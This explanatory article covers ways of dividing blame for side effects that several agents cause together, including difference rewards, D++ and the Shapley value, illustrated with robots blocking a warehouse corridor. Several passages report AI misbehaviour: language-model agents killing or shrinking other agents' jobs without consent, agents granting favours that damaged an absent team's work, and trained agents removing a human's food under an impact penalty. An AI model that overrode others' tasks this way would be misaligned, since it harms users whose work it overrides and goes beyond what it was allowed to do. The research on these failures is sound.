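# Dividing blame for side effects that several agents cause together: marginal contribution, difference rewards and the Shapley value

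## Side effects that agents produce together, and the penalty to be divided

In research on automated planning and machine learning, a side effect is an unintended, undesirable change to the environment that an agent's task description leaves out. An agent here is any program that chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a driving system or software that edits files. When several agents cause a side effect together, the people who run them often have a figure for the total damage but not for each agent's share. Schemes for dividing the total come from game theory, multi-agent learning and, more recently, work on side effects itself. Different schemes can divide the same damage differently, even in a warehouse with only two or three robots.

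### What a planner's model leaves out

Most familiar examples of side effects involve one machine. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys every traffic rule, but drives through a puddle at speed and soaks the people beside it. It also describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Both machines did their tasks, perhaps as well as their information allowed.

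*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a side effect caused by missing information. A robot has to push a box from one spot to another as fast as possible. Its model includes everything that affects speed, but nobody thought to include a rug, so the robot dirties the rug by pushing the box across it.

A designer could add the rug to the reward, but the list of such things has no end. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split an agent's reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings regardless of the task. The first part is fairly easy to write because the designer has the task in mind. The second has to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. This relates it to the frame problem,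 an old difficulty in artificial intelligence, which is that a description of an action must specify what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues quote an earlier observation that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. For example, a planner that scores plans only on time will choose one that saves a second, however much dirt it leaves on the rug.

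### One penalty for several robots

The usual mathematical form of such a model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries), a set of actions, a transition function *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Planning means computing the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

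E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ]

In this literature, an agent has an "incentive" to do something when doing it raises that total. The word doesn't imply that the robot wants anything.

With several robots, the joint state is the list of all their individual states, and the joint policy is the list of their policies. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies fleets in which each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, so each robot can plan as if the others did not exist. Three robots with 1,000 states each then need three plans over 1,000 states, whereas a joint plan would have to cover a billion joint states.

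Side effects spoil this arrangement. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's example is a warehouse where robots carry shelves through a narrow corridor that human workers also use. One robot with a large shelf causes no trouble, or next to none. Several at once block the way. No robot's model mentions this, and a central monitor that does have a measure of the harm reports a joint penalty: one number for the side effects of all the robots' actions together. (Penalties are positive numbers here, and larger is worse.)

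A little algebra shows why nobody can repair the separate models by adding a suitable penalty to each. Suppose that two robots cause a penalty of 6 when both are in the corridor and 0 otherwise, and suppose that this penalty were the sum of a term *f* for robot A, which depends only on whether A is in or out, and a term *g* for robot B. Then

*f*(out) + *g*(out) = 0, *f*(in) + *g*(out) = 0, *f*(out) + *g*(in) = 0.

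Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives *f*(in) + *g*(in) = 0. But the penalty with both robots inside is 6, so no such terms exist. Penalizing each robot based only on its own action can therefore only approximate the joint penalty, because the right penalty for A entering the corridor depends on what B does.

Several recent papers argue that agents that are harmless alone can do harm together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for forbidden outcomes that require two capabilities at once. If two agents each have a different one of those capabilities, they can reach the outcome together but not separately. Spera is affiliated with a company that has a provisional patent on the method, and acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also argue that safety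 proofs for single agents built on language models do not carry over to a group of them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives experimental evidence of something close to this. It compared teams of language-model agents, which had separate users but shared one resource, with a single agent that served everybody. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers' agents drew on a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The loss was mostly unfinished work, so these are not side effects in the strict sense. But the experimenters chose requests that the models could handle individually, which suggests that the shortfall came from combining the agents.

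Even when feedback shows that a joint action did harm, someone still has to identify the agent whose actions produced it. Saisubramanian and colleagues listed this among their open questions in 2020.

### Three blocked corridors

Three small cases make the problem concrete. In all of them a blocked corridor costs 6, however many robots block it.

- **The pair case.** Robots A and B are both in the corridor. They block it only when both are in it.
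- **The spare-robot case.** Robots A, B and C are all in the corridor. Any two of them would block it, and the third adds nothing.
- **The wide-shelf case.** A, B and C are again all in the corridor, and A carries a wide shelf. A blocks the corridor together with at least one other robot. B and C can pass each other, so those two alone leave it open.

The second case has a milder counterpart in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations, where the penalty levels off as robots accumulate. They reason that an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes hardly any difference. In the spare-robot case, the extra robot adds no penalty at all. This is an example of overdetermination, in which more agents act harmfully than are needed to cause the harm, so changing any one agent's action would not prevent it.

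To compare the robots' parts, we ask what would have happened if some of them had acted differently while the rest acted as they did. This hypothetical case is called a counterfactual, and it needs a default, the behaviour that replaces a robot's actual behaviour. Doing nothing is often a poor default. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driving system does nothing, and a warehouse robot that stops halfway down the corridor still occupies it. In the three cases, each robot's default is therefore to take its shelf along another aisle, where it harms nobody.

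*N* is the set of all the robots. A coalition *S* is any subset of *N*, including the empty one, and its members need not have agreed to act together. The harm function *v*(*S*) is the penalty that results when the robots in *S* act as they did and all the others follow their defaults. In the pair case, *v*({A}) = *v*({B}) = 0 and *v*({A, B}) = 6. The harm is 0 when no robot is in the corridor.

The harm function describes what a coalition does unaided. For somebody who wants the corridor open again, another quantity is often more useful: the removable harm *D*(*S*), the penalty that disappears when the robots in *S* change and all the others stay as they were. With fixed defaults,

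*D*(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *S*).

In the pair case, *D*({A}) = 6 − *v*({B}) = 6, and likewise *D*({B}) = 6. Neither robot does harm alone, but either could remove all of their joint harm by itself. The results for the two cases with three robots are as follows.

| Coalition *S* | Spare robot: *v*(*S*) | Spare robot: *D*(*S*) | Wide shelf: *v*(*S*) | Wide shelf: *D*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
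| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the spare-robot case, no robot can remove any harm by changing alone, because the other two still block the corridor, but any two can remove all of it by changing together. With the wide shelf, A can clear the corridor alone. B and C can clear it only if both leave, even though they do no harm as a pair. The single-robot rows also show that *D* need not add up to the harm. Its entries sum to 0 in the spare-robot case, 6 in the wide-shelf case and 12 in the pair case.

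### Charging every robot the whole penalty

The simplest policy is to give each robot the full penalty of 6 rather than dividing it. The advantage is that if a robot changes its behaviour and the harm falls, its own penalty falls by the same amount, so a robot that can clear the corridor has an incentive equal to the full benefit of clearing it.

However, penalizing each robot for the full harm makes the total penalty grow with the number of robots, even when the damage does not. For a blocked corridor with a harm of 6, two robots receive a total penalty of 12, three receive 18, and ten receive 60. Two robots that cause a harm of 20 receive a total of 40. An operator who ranked problems by total penalty would therefore attend to the ten robots' blocked corridor first, although it is the smaller harm.

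Giving every robot the full penalty also penalizes robots that had nothing to do with the harm. If a third robot, D, is added to the pair case and waits at the loading dock throughout, it receives the same penalty of 6 as the others. D cannot reduce this penalty by driving more carefully, but it can prevent the harm and raise its score by 6 if it parks across B's path so that B never reaches the corridor. B's delivery then fails, but this does not lower D's score, since D's objective contains only its own deliveries.

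Researchers who design impact measures, which are penalties on an agent for changing its environment, call this problem clinginess. The agent holds back other agents' effects as well as its own. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a formal test, which removes the task reward and leaves only the penalty. If the default policy is then no longer the best one, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. D fails this test because, even with no deliveries to make, it does better by leaving the dock to obstruct B.

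The behaviour also turns up in trained agents. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt added no steps to its route. Some of the penalties they tested measured change from the starting state, so they counted the human's meal as damage. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Under two of the three penalties that used the starting state, agents took the food away and scored 0. The third penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so the agent could not reduce it by interfering. Agents scored close to 1 when the penalty instead measured change from what would have happened had the agent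 done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues designed this world to expose the behaviour, so the result shows that trained agents can act on the incentive, but not how common this is elsewhere.

Interference is not always bad for the group. In the shared-budget experiments of Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. These agents were each pursuing their own user's goal, so a joint penalty did not cause the takeovers. Still, an operator who penalizes every robot for all the side effects should expect some of the reduction in the penalty to come from robots overriding one another, and the owners of the overridden tasks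 may object.

Whether one robot can interfere with another depends on the model. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that a robot's movements depend only on its own actions, so D cannot delay B in their model, although it could in a real aisle.

At the other extreme, if each robot were excused from everything that passes through another robot's actions, a robot could escape the penalty by leaving its wide shelf where B has to carry it through the corridor. The established schemes fall between these extremes. The difference reward compares the group's score with the score it would get if a default replaced one agent's behaviour. The Shapley value averages how much an agent adds to the harm over all the orders in which the agents could join the group.

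### What the shares are for

Papers in this field call an agent's share its "blame", by which they mean a computed number, not a moral judgment. A and B followed the best policies their models allowed, and the omission was in the models. Some side effects are also unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, even a perfectly informed car has to drive through one, so an agent can receive a large share even when it had no better route.

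The shares can serve three purposes, and a scheme that is good for one may be poor for another. The first is description. After an incident, an operator wants to know who contributed and by how much, and will probably want the shares to add up to the penalty of 6 for the blocked corridor. It would then be odd to report zero for all three robots in the spare-robot case, since the corridor was blocked and nobody else was in it.

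When the share is used as an incentive, it enters a robot's objective, and its effect depends on how it changes with the robot's behaviour. An incentive can also suppress behaviour the operator wants to keep. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted one another favours, some of which damaged an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The paper also tested plain description, using automatic feedback that traced broken tests to the code responsible. It suggests that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely.

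The last purpose is to choose which agents should replan, that is, compute a new policy after a penalty is added to the objective. Recomputing every policy in a large fleet is impractical, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian use their method, RECON, to divide the joint penalty into individual ones, then rank the robots by blame and update only those at the top. In the wide-shelf case, the operator needs the ranking to put A first, and the exact size of A's share hardly matters. In the spare-robot case, two of the three robots have to leave before the corridor opens, but any scheme that treats the three alike gives them equal shares, so the operator has to pick the two by some other means.

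## Marginal contribution and the difference reward

One way to assign blame to a single robot is to change only that robot and measure how much the penalty falls. This reduction is the robot's marginal contribution, *D*({*i*}), the removable harm of a coalition with one member.

A monitor needs one evaluation of the penalty for what happened and one more for each robot, so four for a fleet of three. The corridor cases give these figures:

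| Case | A | B | C | Sum | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 6 | 6 | – | 12 | 6 |
| Spare robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Wide shelf | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The shares may not add up to the harm, so they are a poor measure of who caused it. Researchers in multi-agent learning have still relied on the same comparison since the 1990s because it is useful as an incentive.

### The incentive argument

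Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, studied systems of many learning agents in which each agent maximizes a private score, while the designer cares about one score *G* for the whole group. They later called such systems collectives. The designer's problem is to choose the private scores. One of their proposals compares *G* with the value it would have if the agent "had never existed", and they named it the wonderful life utility after the Frank Capra film. Later papers mostly call it the difference reward:

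difference reward of *i* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ).

Here *z* lists what all the agents do, *z*₋ᵢ is the same list without agent *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the default that takes *i*'s place. In the warehouse, *G* is the negative of the joint penalty, so a higher score is better. A robot with a marginal contribution of 6 has a difference reward of −6 if both calculations use the same default.

The argument for it takes two lines. Suppose that agent *i* switches from action *a* to action *b* while everybody else carries on as before. Its own action does not appear in the subtracted term, so that term cancels:

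[*G*(*b*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*c*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)] − [*G*(*a*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*c*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)] = *G*(*b*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*a*, *z*₋ᵢ).

Anything that raises the agent's own signal therefore raises the group's score by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" when each agent's score and the group's score always move in the same direction. They prove that this happens exactly when each agent's score is an increasing function of *G*, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. Charging every robot the whole penalty also satisfies this condition.

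The proof requires only that the default not depend on what the agent actually did. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same condition to teams of language-model agents. An agent's credit there is the team's reward minus the reward after removing that agent, and the comparison case may not depend on the removed agent's actual output.

The guarantee covers one agent changing at a time. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that when every agent does its best given what the others do, no agent can improve the outcome alone. Several agents changing together might still improve it. In the spare-robot case, for example, no robot can open the corridor alone, but any two can.

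The difference reward also doesn't remove the incentive to interfere. The robot that waits at the loading dock in the pair case now has a penalty of 0 instead of 6, which is fairer. But if it parks across B's path and prevents the blockage, its difference reward rises from 0 to 6, because A and B would have blocked the corridor without that robot. The gain is 6, the same as under the full penalty, because the two signals differ only by a term that the robot cannot influence. A *G* that also counts deliveries would help, because B's failed delivery would then lower the interfering robot's signal.

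The subtraction reduces noise. Suppose the joint penalty covers fifty corridors and adds 6 for each one that is blocked. A's choice changes the total by at most 6, while the other robots' choices in the other corridors can change it by up to 294. A learning algorithm that receives only the total has to detect A's effect among those larger changes. The difference reward cancels them, because the other corridors are equally blocked with or without A. Wolpert and Tumer use the term "learnability" for how strongly a score responds to an agent's own action compared with everyone else's. Their example is a man in Peoria, Illinois, whose effect on the country's economic output would be very hard to detect.

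A score that depended only on A's action would have no such noise, but the guarantee would no longer hold. In the pair case, A's move changes the group's score only when B is in the corridor, and a function of A's action alone cannot account for where B is.

### Choosing the default

Any default that ignores the agent's actual behaviour satisfies the proof, so the choice of default doesn't affect the incentive, but it can change the blame completely. The next table compares five defaults for A in the pair case, with B in the corridor. Negative blame is credit for reducing the harm.

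| Default for A | Penalty under the default | A's blame if it uses the corridor | A's blame if it uses the other aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is absent | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A stops halfway down the corridor | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| A's average behaviour, in the corridor half the time | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| A's average behaviour, in the corridor nine times in ten | 5.4 | 0.6 | −5.4 |
| A's best alternative | 0 | 6 | 0 |

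In every row, A does better by 6 if it takes the other aisle. But its blame for the same trip through the corridor ranges from 0 to 6, depending on the default. Someone who only wants a training signal can therefore pick the default for convenience, but anyone using the number to describe A's blame has to defend that choice.

Removing the agent is the simplest option, and *Graphical Models in Continuous Domains for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Proper and Tumer, 2013) defines the difference reward this way. But this method can assign a robot blame for something it could not avoid. If the other aisle is shut and every route open to A leaves the corridor blocked, removal still gives A a blame of 6, while comparing A with its best alternative gives 0. Rustagi and Saisubramanian start from the comparison with the best alternative. They subtract the lowest penalty the robot could have reached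 from the current penalty, so that robots already doing their best receive less blame.

The original version uses a fixed null action. Wolpert and Tumer set the agent's part of the record to zeros and recompute *G*, without working out how the system would then have developed. The altered record need not be physically possible. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the record and the formula for *G*, but it works only if the zeros also replace everything that the agent influenced. If A has pushed B's shelf into the corridor, deleting A but leaving the shelf there misses part of A's effect, and the guarantee no longer holds.

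Averaging over the agent's possible actions gives what Tumer and Wolpert call the aristocrat utility. They show that, under certain approximations, it has the best signal-to-noise ratio of any difference reward. They tested it on the problem of choosing a subset of inaccurate measuring devices whose average error is closest to zero. One learning agent per device decided whether to include it. With 100 agents, those that learned from the group's score did worse than a simple search, and those that used the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat the search by a factor of about twenty. As the number of devices grew, the version with a fixed default improved only about as fast as random choice. Defaults that are equally good in the incentive proof can therefore perform very differently in training.

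When the average is used to assign blame, though, a robot that nearly always blocks the corridor gets a blame of only 0.6 for doing it again (fourth row of the table), because it is compared with its own usual behaviour. The same can happen in *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), which draws the default at random from the agent's stored experience. The method suits agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, which can't all be listed. But if nine tenths of A's stored trips went through the corridor, nine in ten defaults would also block it, and A's blame on those occasions would be 0.

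### Why the shares miss the total

With two robots, a short calculation gives the gap between the marginal contributions and the harm. A's contribution is *v*({A, B}) − *v*({B}) and B's is *v*({A, B}) − *v*({A}), so

*D*({A}) + *D*({B}) − *v*({A, B}) = *v*({A, B}) − *v*({A}) − *v*({B}).

The right-hand side is the harm the two do together minus the harm each would do alone. In the pair case it is 6 − 0 − 0 = 6, so the shares exceed the harm by 6. If A and B each carried a shelf wide enough to block the corridor alone, it would be 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, and each robot's share of the blame would be 0. The shares therefore add up to too much blame when the actions are complementary and too little when they are redundant.

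The rule extends to larger groups. If the robots are added one at a time, the amounts of harm they add on arrival sum to the total harm. A robot's marginal contribution is the harm it would add if it arrived last. If each robot adds more harm when more of the others are already there, its marginal contribution is at least what it added on arrival, so the marginal contributions sum to at least the total harm. If each adds less, they sum to at most the total harm. For example, if ten robots block a passage only when all ten are in it, each would have a blame of 6, the whole penalty, for a total of 60.

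In the spare-robot case, the second robot to arrive adds 6 and the third adds 0, so the robots complement each other up to the second and are redundant after that. A robot's marginal contribution is what it adds when it arrives last, so it reflects only the redundancy. Every robot would likewise get a blame near 0 in the crowded corridors of Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations, where an eleventh robot makes hardly any difference.

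In the wide-shelf case the blame adds up to the right total, but only by coincidence. B and C get nothing because each could replace the other as A's partner. If C had stayed at the loading dock, B's blame would rise from 0 to 6 even though B had done nothing differently. For an operator who can change only one robot, assigning 6 to A and 0 to both B and C is still right, since A is the only robot whose behavior alone could be changed to clear the corridor.

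### A signal that need not add up

The wrong total may be harmless in training, because Wolpert and Tumer's condition doesn't constrain the sum of the signals. In the pair case, the 12 is the sum of penalties from two separate objective functions, each of which correctly sets the benefit of leaving the corridor at 6. Halving the penalties to correct the total would make each robot's incentive too small. If A's detour caused a loss of 4 through late deliveries, it would still be worth making to remove a harm of 6, but a penalty of 3 would not be enough to make A take it.

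Recent evidence supports this defence, at least in simulation. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) on a grid where fire spreads partly at random. The learning algorithm stayed the same while the reward changed. For the difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without one agent's firefighting, and the extra burning was that agent's credit. The score was the burning time of each cell, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better:

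| Signal each agent learned from | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's reward, the same for all | 26.6% |
| A count of cells treated on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a trained network | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of training runs, and it kept its lead over the shared reward when Moghaddasi changed the rules on water and firelines. The replays have to use the same random events. With separate random draws, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger, and 46.9% of the credits were negative, although treating a cell can never increase the burning. The choice of default hardly mattered here, since replacing the agent's whole action with standing still gave the same credit as deleting only its firefighting in all 256 cases that Moghaddasi checked.

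The estimated credit in the last row follows COMA, a learning method from 2018 that avoids the extra simulations. A network called a critic predicts the team's return for each action an agent could take, and the agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average over all its actions. This is the aristocrat utility with a learned *G*. Four trained critics predicted the team's return well, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. Half of the agents' policies trained on this credit also stopped changing, although preventing this did not improve the results. An operator without a simulator to restore should therefore be cautious about using a learned critic to assign blame, even if the critic predicts the total penalty accurately.

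Redundancy occurs in this benchmark as well. When two agents treat the same cell in the same way, both earn zero, but either can earn more by treating another cell, so each has an incentive to move. This defence fails in the spare-robot case. A's difference reward is 0 whether it stays in the corridor or leaves, because B and C still block the way. A therefore has no incentive to choose one over the other, and its route depends only on its delivery schedule.

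Some randomness in the other robots' behavior helps a little. Suppose B and C each leave the corridor 5% of the time while exploring. A's presence then matters only when exactly one of them is inside, which happens 9.5% of the time, so its expected penalty for using the corridor is 0.095 × 6 = 0.57. If the detour lowers A's reward by more than that, A stays in the corridor. With fixed policies, as in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's planning problem, this signal disappears.

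Wolpert and Tumer's theorem shows that a better default cannot solve the problem. Once the others' behaviour is fixed, every factored score is an increasing function of *G*. A's choice doesn't change *G*, so it can't change a factored score either. Any signal that gives A a higher score for leaving the corridor while B and C stay is therefore not factored and lacks the guarantee.

### Adding copies of an agent

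One variant, D++, does give it up, to handle tasks that need several agents at once. Suppose a point of interest on Mars is worth 10, but only if three rovers observe it together. The first rover to arrive has a difference reward of 0, the same as a rover that went somewhere useless. Proper and Tumer saw the effect in simulations with ten rovers. Difference rewards were very useful when the rovers started crowded together, but contributed nothing when they started scattered and had to meet in threes.

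Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, add imaginary partners instead of removing the agent. With *n* copies of agent *i* added,

D++(*i*, *n*) = [*G*(*z* with *n* more copies of *i*) − *G*(*z*)] / *n*.

For the first rover at the point of interest, adding one copy changes nothing, but adding two completes the group and gives a reward of 10/2 = 5. The algorithm first checks whether a full set of copies would give more than the ordinary difference reward. If so, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises. Otherwise, it keeps the ordinary difference reward. Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that teams trained this way outperformed teams trained on the difference reward or on the group's score in simulated exploration with 9 or 12 robots.

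Adding imaginary copies of an agent works poorly when the task needs different kinds of agent. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer had each rover learn which type of partner to imagine, which outperformed choosing the type at random by over 40%. The same difficulty arises in the wide-shelf case. If B is alone in the corridor, adding a copy of B causes no harm, because two ordinary shelves can pass each other. Only adding an imaginary A would show that B can help to block the corridor.

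When applied to penalties, D++ works as a warning. In the pair case, if A is alone in the corridor, its marginal contribution is 0, but adding one copy of A would block the way, so D++ gives A a penalty of 6. This could be useful if B is likely to arrive. If B never comes, A makes an unnecessary detour because D++ lacks the guarantee. The term it subtracts is the actual group score, which A's own action affects.

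D++ does not help in the spare-robot case. The corridor is already blocked, so adding a fourth or fifth robot changes nothing, and each robot's D++ value is 6 − 6 = 0. Adding imaginary partners reveals harm that would happen with one more robot, but here the corridor would stay blocked even if any one robot left. Detecting this harm requires removing two robots at once, or asking what each robot would have added if fewer of the others had been there.

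## The Shapley value and its axioms

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that considers each robot's contribution alongside every possible number of others. Suppose all the robots begin with their defaults and switch, one at a time, to what they actually did. Each switch adds some harm or none. A robot's Shapley value is the harm its switch adds, averaged over all the orders in which the robots could switch.

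Three robots can switch in six orders. In the wide-shelf case, where A blocks the corridor together with either B or C, they add these amounts:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A completes the blockage unless it comes first. B and C each complete it only when they come second, after A. The shares of A, B and C are therefore 4, 1 and 1, whereas their marginal contributions were 6, 0 and 0.

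In the pair case, whichever robot comes second adds 6, so A and B get 3 each. In the spare-robot case, the second robot again adds 6 and the third adds nothing. Each robot comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 2, although all three had a marginal contribution of 0.

The orders are only a way of averaging. It makes no difference to the shares which robot actually entered the corridor first.

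### From orders to coalitions

Ten robots have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 coalitions, so it helps to group the orders. What robot *i* adds depends on which robots come before it, not on how they are arranged. If *S* is a coalition without *i*, its members can come first in |*S*|! arrangements, where |*S*| is the number of robots in *S*. Then comes *i*, and the remaining robots can follow in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! arrangements, where *n* is the number of all robots. Exactly the members of *S* therefore precede *i* in |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! of the *n*! orders, and the average over orders becomes a weighted sum over coalitions:

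φᵢ(*v*) = Σ over all *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

With three robots, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single robot and 1/3 for joining both. For A in the wide-shelf case this gives

⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 6 = 4,

the same as the table. The marginal contribution is the difference in the last term alone.

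We get the same weights if we first draw the number of robots ahead of *i*, with every number from 0 to *n* − 1 equally likely, and then pick that many of the other robots at random. Shapley (1967) described the value in this sense in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". If every coalition is equally likely instead, we get the Banzhaf index, whose shares need not add up to the harm.

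*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2021) gives a third form of the formula that is easier to estimate by eye. The paper is about firms that fix prices, but the algebra holds for any harm function. Each agent starts with an equal share, *v*(*N*)/*n*. For each coalition size from 1 to *n* − 1, the formula then subtracts the average harm of the coalitions of that size without *i* from the average harm of those with *i*, and adds 1/*n* of the difference to *i*'s share.

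In the wide-shelf case, each robot starts with a share of 2. Single robots cause no harm, so coalitions of size 1 don't change the shares. Each pair with A causes a harm of 6 and the pair without A causes none, so A's share rises by 6/3 = 2, to 4. The pairs with B cause an average harm of 3 and the pair without B causes 6, so B's share falls by 3/3 = 1, to 1.

### Four conditions on a fair division

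Shapley's argument for this average starts from axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) lists four: efficiency, symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to *v*(*N*). Serrano says the condition should have another name, because dividing the whole amount isn't always efficient in the economic sense. Applied to harm, it means only that no part is left unassigned or counted twice. Marginal contributions meet the other three conditions but not efficiency.

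Under symmetry, two robots get the same share if they add the same harm to every coalition that contains neither of them. Without this condition, their shares could differ just because their serial numbers do. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) gives an example of a rule that breaks only this condition. The rule averages marginal contributions over one fixed order and its reverse, and ignores all other orders. In the wide-shelf case, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A give shares of 3 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C, although B and C are interchangeable.

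Under the null-player condition, a robot that adds nothing to any coalition gets no blame. Equal division meets the other three conditions, but it would assign a blame of 2 to the robot that waits at the loading dock throughout the pair case. Napel and Welter point out that, with the null-player condition, a firm owes nothing in a region where it played no part, even if an investigator lists it there by mistake. A monitor can likewise include every robot in the building without changing any robot's Shapley value. Far fewer robots are null players than have a marginal contribution of 0. In the spare-robot case nobody is a null player, since each robot adds 6 when exactly one other is in the corridor.

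Additivity requires that when a penalty is the sum of two others, each robot's share of it equals the sum of its shares of the two. The rule "divide the harm equally among all robots that are not null players" meets the other three conditions but violates this one. Suppose A and B together block one corridor, causing a harm of 6, and C alone blocks another, also causing a harm of 6. If the monitor reports the corridors separately, A and B get 3 each and C gets 6. If it reports one penalty of 12, each robot gets 4, so A's share rises only because the two penalties were reported as one.

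Serrano considers additivity the condition with the least moral content, mainly a way to keep the calculation simple. That seems too harsh when harms are separate, as in the example of the two corridors. But additivity doesn't imply that harms are separate. If blocking both corridors at once traps the workers and carries a penalty of 20, the joint penalty exceeds the sum of the two separate penalties by 8, and additivity doesn't determine how to divide that excess.

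Shapley himself used only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covered null players. It requires the shares within a group *T* to add up to *v*(*T*) whenever *T* accounts for all the harm, meaning that *v*(*S*) for any group *S* equals the harm from just the members of *S* who are in *T*. Adding a null player to *T* leaves *v*(*T*) unchanged, so that player's share must be 0.

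### Why only one rule meets them

The proof of uniqueness splits the harm function into unanimity games, each simple enough that the conditions determine how to divide its harm. In a unanimity game, the harm is some fixed amount if every member of a coalition *T* is present, and 0 otherwise. The pair case is one example. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) restates the fact that every harm function splits into multiples of unanimity games in exactly one way.

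The pieces can be found by starting with the smallest coalitions. The amount for *T* is *v*(*T*) minus the amounts already assigned to smaller coalitions inside *T*. In the wide-shelf case, each single robot gets 0, the pairs {A, B} and {A, C} get 6 each, and {B, C} gets 0. The amount for all three robots is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which corrects for the two pairs counting the same blocked corridor twice.

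Within each piece, the robots outside *T* are null players and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to the amount. Additivity then lets us sum the pieces:

| Piece | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 if A and B are both present | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 if A and C are both present | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −6 if all three are present | −2 | −2 | −2 |
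| Sum | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each step had only one possible result, so at most one rule can meet all four conditions. The average over orders does meet them. In every order, the additions sum to *v*(*N*), a null player adds 0, and a player's additions under two harm functions sum to its addition under the combined function. Symmetry holds because swapping two interchangeable robots in every order gives the same set of orders.

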